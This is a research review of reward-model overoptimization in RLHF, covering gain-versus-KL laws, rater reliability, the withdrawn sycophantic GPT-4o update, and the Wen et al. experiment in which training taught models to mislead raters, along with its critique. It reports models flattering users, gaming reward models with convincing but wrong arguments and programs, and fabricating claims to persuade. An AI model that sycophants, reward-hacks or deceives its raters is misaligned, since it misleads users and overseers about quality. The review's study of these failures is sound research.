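Let Z be the proxy score, rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let h be an output's human rating minus the average rating. Then

A = √2 · average(h·Z),

B = average(h·Z²) − ⅔ · average(h·Z) · average(Z³).

A depends on how closely the proxy follows the raters, because the average of h·Z is the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B describes how the curve bends. Its first term is negative if raters give below-average ratings to outputs with extreme proxy scores, high or low. Its second term corrects for skew in the proxy scores. If a few outputs have very high scores, moving weight to them increases KL more, so the gain at a given KL is smaller.

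To derive the law, let s be the strength of the reweighting in units of Z. For small s, the gain is s·average(h·Z) + ½s²·average(h·Z²), and KL is ½s² + ⅓s³·average(Z³). Solving the KL expression for s gives s ≈ √2·d − ⅔·average(Z³)·d², and substituting this into the gain gives A and B. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 and the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, A is 0.71. At a KL of 0.10, d is 0.32 and the predicted gain from the first term is 0.22. If B is −0.3, including the second term lowers the predicted gain to 0.19.

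The law has the same form as the 2022 best-of-n law, d(α − βd), with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Almost any smooth curve that starts at zero looks like a straight line with a slight bend near its start, so the match does not confirm either law. Choi and colleagues proved their law only for small KL, whereas Gao and colleagues fitted theirs to measurements over a wide range.

The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the outputs and predicted the gain on the other 70%, with 50 random splits for each proxy. The table gives results at a KL of 0.10. Each row uses its own rating scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

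| Outputs | Proxy | Average gain in human rating | Average error with A only | Average error with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (SummEval) | one rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations (WMT MQM) | one rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories (OpenMEVA-MAGS) | one rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The forecasts were good, though fitting a curve to the same 30% of outputs worked about as well. A forecast based only on the consistency of the ratings did much worse. Its error for the GPT-4o proxy was 0.151, more than twice the error of predicting no gain. Consistent ratings make the human standard easier to measure, but a given proxy may still track it poorly.

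None of this depends on whether the raters are right. Suppose each human rating is the sum of verified quality and an error that all the raters share, and that this error is independent of quality and accounts for a quarter of the variance in the ratings. A proxy that imitates the ratings will pick up both parts. To first order, rater error will then make up a quarter of both the predicted gain and the gain that the held-out ratings confirm. The forecast can therefore match the held-out ratings and still overstate the improvement in quality.

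The tests also stop at a KL of 0.10 nats, long before overoptimization would appear. Even best-of-2 sampling usually exceeds that, with a KL of up to 0.19. The 2022 experiment went to about 10 nats, which is a hundred times the KL and ten times the distance d. With the illustrative best-of-n coefficients used earlier (α = 1, β = 0.25), the gain falls 8% below the straight line at a KL of 0.10 and 79% below it at 10 nats. Choi and colleagues interpret a negative B as a sign that gains are starting to level off, not as a forecast of decline.

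The researchers did train one model, but people did not rate the result. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without scoring new outputs during training. One reward model chose the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt, giving 968 pairs, and a second reward model measured the gain. At an average KL of 0.04, the trained policy gained 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have gained at the same KL. Much of the KL from real training therefore came from changes that did not raise the second model's score. But that second model was again a learned gold model, and the researchers calculated the gain by reweighting 32 existing answers per prompt rather than by generating new ones.

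### Votes on policies trained with nine reward models

A more direct test is to train a policy with each of several reward models and ask people which policy they prefer. This is usually too expensive, so Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did it once to find out which cheaper tests predict the outcome. According to *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post on the project, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each of nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers from this pool, then trained a policy on each set of choices with DPO. They put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users ask a question, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

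Across 12,190 votes, the untrained model scored 1178. Five of the trained policies scored higher, between 1189 and 1216. Four scored between 1172 and 1176, which is indistinguishable from the untrained model given the margin of error of about 10 points. On the usual Elo scale, the best policy's 38-point lead means it would win about 55% of votes against the untrained model.

The votes show that training this policy with some widely used reward models produced no improvement that users valued. They cannot show overoptimization, because the researchers trained each policy at only one strength, on answers that the untrained model had written. A reward model's accuracy at picking the answer that Arena users had preferred predicted its policy's score better than its accuracy at picking correct answers did. Frick and colleagues explain that correctness and human preference do not always align.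 A reward model's performance in its weakest categories also predicted the score better than its average performance did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

In their results, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judging by its name scores answers by length, matched users' votes on 59.8% of pairs from hard prompts, slightly better than the 59.3% for a 340-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. On questions with known answers, the baseline preferred the correct answer only 46% of the time, which is worse than chance, while NVIDIA's model did so 61% of the time. These figures show that a rule can predict votes fairly well without tracking correctness at all. They don't prove that users voted for wrong answers because they were long, since the votes and the known answers come from different questions.

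### How stable the ratings are

Changes in raters' preferences between measurements can distort a human-rated curve. If 30% of raters become 10 percentage points more favourable to a certain kind of answer, the average preference moves by 3 points, enough to create or hide a small decline. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this by comparing an unoptimized policy's summaries with the human-written ones in most batches, and the result stayed roughly constant.

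Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They tested raters' consistency in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters leaned in one direction, so their effect would not average out.

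Some human comparisons are still useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as would be the case with the "pls halp" summaries. The danger is greatest for contested or unfamiliar questions, where a small change in who the raters are or how the question is asked could change the curve as much as optimization does.

Expert ratings are not always more consistent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 answers by four language models to invented messages about mental health. Their reliability on the rubric's eight scales ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the topics where a bad answer could do the most damage. Interviews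 suggested that each psychiatrist had a coherent approach. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

Disagreement among experts makes a blind spot hard to define as well as to measure. If a reply cites an invented clinical trial, there is a better check than an ordinary rater's judgment. But if three qualified psychiatrists disagree on principle about a reply to a suicidal person, averaging their scores does not provide a better check. The designers have to decide which approach they want the model to follow before anyone can say what raters have missed.

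### Annotators, users and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The raters in these studies are either paid annotators or users. Paid annotators, such as Stiennon and colleagues' contractors and the crowdworkers who labelled AlpacaFarm's comparisons, judge answers to other people's questions and follow instructions about what counts as good. Users judge answers to their own questions, so they know better what they wanted and may later find out whether the advice worked. But they are untrained, rate only when they feel like it, and have a personal stake in hearing that they are right. A flattering reply about a business plan therefore sways the person who wrote the plan more than it sways an annotator.

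An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when training relies more on user feedback. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

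Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. The release process included no test designed to detect sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the experts' unease, and it released the update.

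This comes close to case D in a real product. User ratings helped to train and approve the model, and at both stages they favoured a quality that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage. A larger A/B test of the same kind would not have revealed the fault. OpenAI's account is limited evidence because it contains no figures, its explanation is described as an early assessment, and it cannot separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

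Within two days of the full release, early usage and feedback, including from users, had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. A single agreeable reply is pleasant and easy to approve, and the flattery becomes obvious only over many replies. Users could therefore recognize it, but a thumbs-up on one message was a poor way to detect it.

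## Studies that compare human approval with verified correctness

Few tasks let researchers measure the proxy's score (P), rater judgment (H) and verified quality (V) together. The task needs a known correct answer, or V can't be measured, but raters must find that answer hard to check, or H and V will hardly differ. Tasks involving long documents or tricky programs meet both conditions when raters have little time.

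*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment of this kind, found that RLHF training made people approve more wrong outputs. In 2026 other researchers reran part of the experiment and found serious flaws in the policy training that change what the human results mean.

### Two tasks and three rewards

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. They kept two choices for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer. The policy had to pick an answer and write an argument for it.

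For the programming task, the policy wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. Each problem comes with unit tests, 34 on average, which run the program on a given input and compare its output with the expected output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to imitate existing answers, then used reinforcement learning against one of three rewards. Two of the rewards were learned reward models for the reading task: a task-specific one trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and a general one trained on about 39,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users.

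There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming experiment. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot study had checked programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between raters, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a proxy shares the raters' main weakness, their reliance on simple tests, but it can't show which errors a learned reward model would pick up.

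The raters for the reading task were 35 native English speakers hired through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question, enough time to read about a fifth of it at an ordinary pace. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

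These raters were probably more careful than most. The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and after a practice phase they dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. Correct verdicts earned more, such as $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task. Raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and no rater saw the same problem twice. They rated their confidence that each output was correct in steps of 25 percentage points, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

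### More approval without more correct answers

For 250 problems per task, the researchers compared outputs from before and after training. Correctness barely changed with any of the three rewards, but approval rose with all of them.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after | Extra wrong outputs approved, per 100 outputs | Extra correct outputs approved, per 100 outputs |
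|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 11 | −5 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 8 | 1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14 | 0 |

The last two columns are estimates from the other figures. Approval consists of the correct and the wrong outputs that raters approve. The error rate consists of the wrong outputs they approve and the correct ones they reject. If correctness stays the same, then

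change in wrong outputs approved = ½ (change in approval + change in error rate),

change in correct outputs approved = ½ (change in approval − change in error rate).

For programs, the first line gives ½ (14.3 + 14.4), or about 14 more wrong programs approved in every 100, and the second gives about zero, so nearly all the extra approval went to programs that did not work. With the task-specific reward model, raters also approved fewer correct answers than before. Their error rate on questions with two choices was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

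Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong cannot explain the increase. Their sampling left about 100 such problems per experiment. With one verdict per output, the margin of error on each increase would be about 13 percentage points, so we can be fairly confident that the rate rose, but not about how much.

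The error rate rose for most raters (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming), so a few gullible raters do not account for the result. Raters did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540).

The false positive rate after training is close to the missing quantity, the share of wrong, high-scoring outputs that raters approve. The match is inexact because the researchers selected outputs by policy rather than by a cutoff on each output's proxy score. After training, raters approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers in the reading task and just under half of the wrong programs. But the tasks were hard to check even before training, when raters approved 30–47% of wrong outputs, so only the increase can be an effect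 of optimization.

Raters' written comments suggest what they missed. After training, arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and invented or selectively quoted evidence seemed more relevant. Wrong programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes raters looked for, and passed the raters' own tests more often.

### Policies trained on correctness

To test whether reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs more convincing whatever the reward, Wen and colleagues trained policies on correctness itself and had raters judge their outputs on 160 of the problems. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the arguments were often unconvincing, and raters tended to answer that they were unsure. In programming, raters' confidence became a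 better predictor of whether the program worked.

This control suggests that the imperfect rewards were the main cause. Training on correctness can still make outputs harder to check, however. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correctness. As training went on, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging the model's work, especially on problems it could not reliably solve. Late in training, much of the text was unintelligible even when the final answer was right. A reward for correctness favours neither misleading arguments nor clear ones.

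### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the experiment they had set out to build on. They first reran the reading task with the general reward model, using the published code, and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But a trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The published starting policy already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

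They traced this to the code that prepared the stories, which cut off each one after a few hundred tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage, before passing it to the policy. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered with certainty. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full text.

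After the cut, a policy that answered the remaining 12–14% of questions perfectly and guessed at the others would be right only about 57% of the time. The policy in the study therefore had little chance to improve, so its correctness staying near 50% is weak evidence about RLHF in general.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. Without the story, a reward model cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so it can only favour arguments that sound right. Because the policy could seldom find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

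The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the rest fit, so the programming policy usually had the information it needed. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that are hard to read. If so, some of the raters' difficulty came from the length limit rather than the reward.

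### A repaired version of one experiment

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy write its justification before its answer. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, so there was no longer any reward hacking, by which they mean a rising reward with falling accuracy.

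The researchers had made several changes at once, so they ran a further test. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. Access to the story therefore seems to account for most of the gain in accuracy, but it cannot be the only reason the decline disappeared, since accuracy did not fall without it either. The new model, the new prompts or some smaller change must have contributed, and no test separated them. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, so the researchers could not do many.

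Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments, so their critique leaves more open than its main result suggests. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same fault, because it was not given the story either, but they did not test it with the fault removed. They also did not retrain the programming policy.

The researchers also did not repeat the human study, so no one knows how persuasive the repaired policy's errors are. At 72% accuracy, 28 of every 100 answers are still wrong. If raters approved 70% of those, as they did in the original experiment, they would approve about 20 wrong answers per 100, compared with 35 when half the answers are wrong. The repaired policy would be much better, but raters would be just as likely to approve any wrong answer they saw.

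Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy probably has to exploit the reward model before it can fool people in the same way. That is reasonable for average quality, but a policy can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more convincing. Curves of reward and accuracy would not show this. The paper's definition of reward hacking also excludes a policy that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance, and the original experiment reported a result close to this.

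### Realistic supervision or a bug?

The original researchers dispute that these features were bugs. They told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time cannot check a long text against every answer, and that human judges in earlier studies had not seen the whole story either. They also point out that popular software for reinforcement learning routinely truncates text, and that leading laboratories may have the computing power to train on long documents but many other companies may not. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, but grant that intention is a matter of degree.

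Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing story. They add that the judges in the earlier work could check an argument against other sources of information.

The reply's strongest point is that real supervision often lacks information, but it is less convincing as a defence of this reward model. A hurried rater who has the passage can at least look for a quotation, as Wen and colleagues' raters could. A reward model that never receives the passage can't check anything, so it is a poor imitation even of a rater with three minutes. The raters' lack of time also doesn't explain why the policy couldn't read the story. A developer who trained a model to answer questions about documents it couldn't see would find accuracy near chance on the first test with known answers.

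Real chatbots face a similar situation, since they get many questions that neither the policy nor the reward model can answer correctly, such as questions about obscure people or minor clinical trials. Rewarding plausible detail on those questions could have the same effect as it had here, even if training goes perfectly on everything else.

### What the human results still support

The critique concerns the training and gives no reason to doubt the raters' verdicts. The raters had the passage, did not know which policy they were judging, and earned more for being right, yet they approved more wrong answers after training than before. Optimizing against a reward that lacks the relevant information can therefore produce errors that people miss. Not everything that fools a reward model looks as absurd to a human reader as the "pls halp" summaries did.

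The general reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena users' votes on unrelated questions, yet the arguments it scored highly also convinced freelancers who were answering questions about stories. The weakness that the policy exploited was evidently not limited to one group of raters or one reward model.

The experiment does not establish how often this happens in ordinary training. The false positive rates of 65% and 70% come from a set-up in which the policy could improve almost nothing except its persuasiveness. The critique weakens the programming result less, but there the researchers had designed the reward to reflect raters' habit of writing simple tests. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback (the withdrawn GPT-4o update is a likely example). They doubt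 that the experiment shows much about how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

### Later studies with people

As recently as November 2026, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* named Wen and colleagues' experiment as the closest earlier result to its own work. Several other studies come close to the three-way comparison, but each lacks part of it.

The closest study is a shopping experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a screen resolution, that the shop's list doesn't show, and has to ask a chatbot about it. The researchers trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A larger language model played the customers and chose between conversations. For one version, it chose immediately after the customer's decision. For the other, it was first given a simulation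 of how the purchase turned out.

Two hundred people then each used one of the two versions. They rated the service from 1 to 5, then learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement. After that, they rated the service again and could return the product. Liang and colleagues defined true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, true utility was the lowest price at which the customer could have met the requirement, divided by the price paid.

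| Feedback used in training | First rating | Rating after learning the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers' first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one chatbot left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. As in cases C and D of the earlier invented table, raters were equally pleased with two policies of very different quality, but these raters were real people. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a customer's first rating and the true utility of the purchase.

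The human study had no group that used the chatbot before training. In simulations of the same kind of training, satisfaction rose as utility fell, but no human ratings confirm that rise. The training feedback also came from a simulated customer, so the experiment cannot show what the policy would have learned from a reward model fitted to real customers' choices. It does show how much the timing of the check matters. The customers were not careless, and they recognized the bad advice as soon as they learned what they had bought.

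A much larger project measured changes of opinion instead of approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models in three experiments. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 of the conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. In one experiment, two Llama models wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing the best of 12 replies is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of at most 1.6 nats per reply.

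With the selection, participants' opinions moved 2.32 percentage points further than without it, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. They also found that persuasive conversations contained more factual claims, and they suspect that the inaccuracy was a by-product. Participants did not penalize the inaccuracy enough to cancel the gain in persuasion. The study does not provide a false positive rate, however, because someone can change an opinion without judging every claim correct.

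Stronger optimization for persuasion may have a larger effect on accuracy. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning against stubborn simulated listeners increased fabricated claims from about one per conversation to more than six. No human listeners took part, so this result concerns only P and V.

Kirchner and colleagues collected all three kinds of measurement in part of their project on school mathematics. They trained a policy only to raise the score of a small verifier, a model that predicts whether a solution is correct, and repeated this over several rounds, retraining the verifier each time. Contractors judged solutions to problems with known answers, and the contractors' accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. However, this was a pilot study with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so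 practice or fatigue could have hidden a change. The verifier was also trained on known answers rather than human ratings, so it could not have learned human mistakes from them.

In the same pilot, contractors judged solutions from a policy rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. As the verifier improved over the rounds, the surviving errors became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them. The pilot's flaws apply here too, but the trend is what we would expect if a better reward model removes the obvious errors first.

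The most relevant evidence on ordinary training comes from Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026). In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, they examined two public models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, at successive stages of development. They tested whether the explanation that comes with an answer helps a rater judge if the answer is right. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater who saw only the answer judged it correctly. Then they averaged the rater's accuracy when shown the explanation over the four groups. A rater who approves everything scores 50% on this measure, however accurate the model is.

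Accuracy rose a great deal during training, but the helpfulness of explanations hardly changed, and on wrong answers it fell after preference training. The fall was clearest on a set of school mathematics problems. Before preference training, the rater used Tulu's explanations to catch 72% of the wrong answers that had fooled the rater without them, compared with 60% afterward. Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models and found that the most accurate ones tended to give the least helpful explanations, again mainly on wrong answers.

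Wen and colleagues compared wrong answers to the same problems, whereas a model that improves leaves behind a different and probably harder set of errors, which may explain part of the drop. More importantly, the raters were language models. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 students on 40 problems and found moderate agreement (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The students were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation. They did not judge outputs from before and after preference training, so it is still unmeasured whether people also miss more of the errors that remain.
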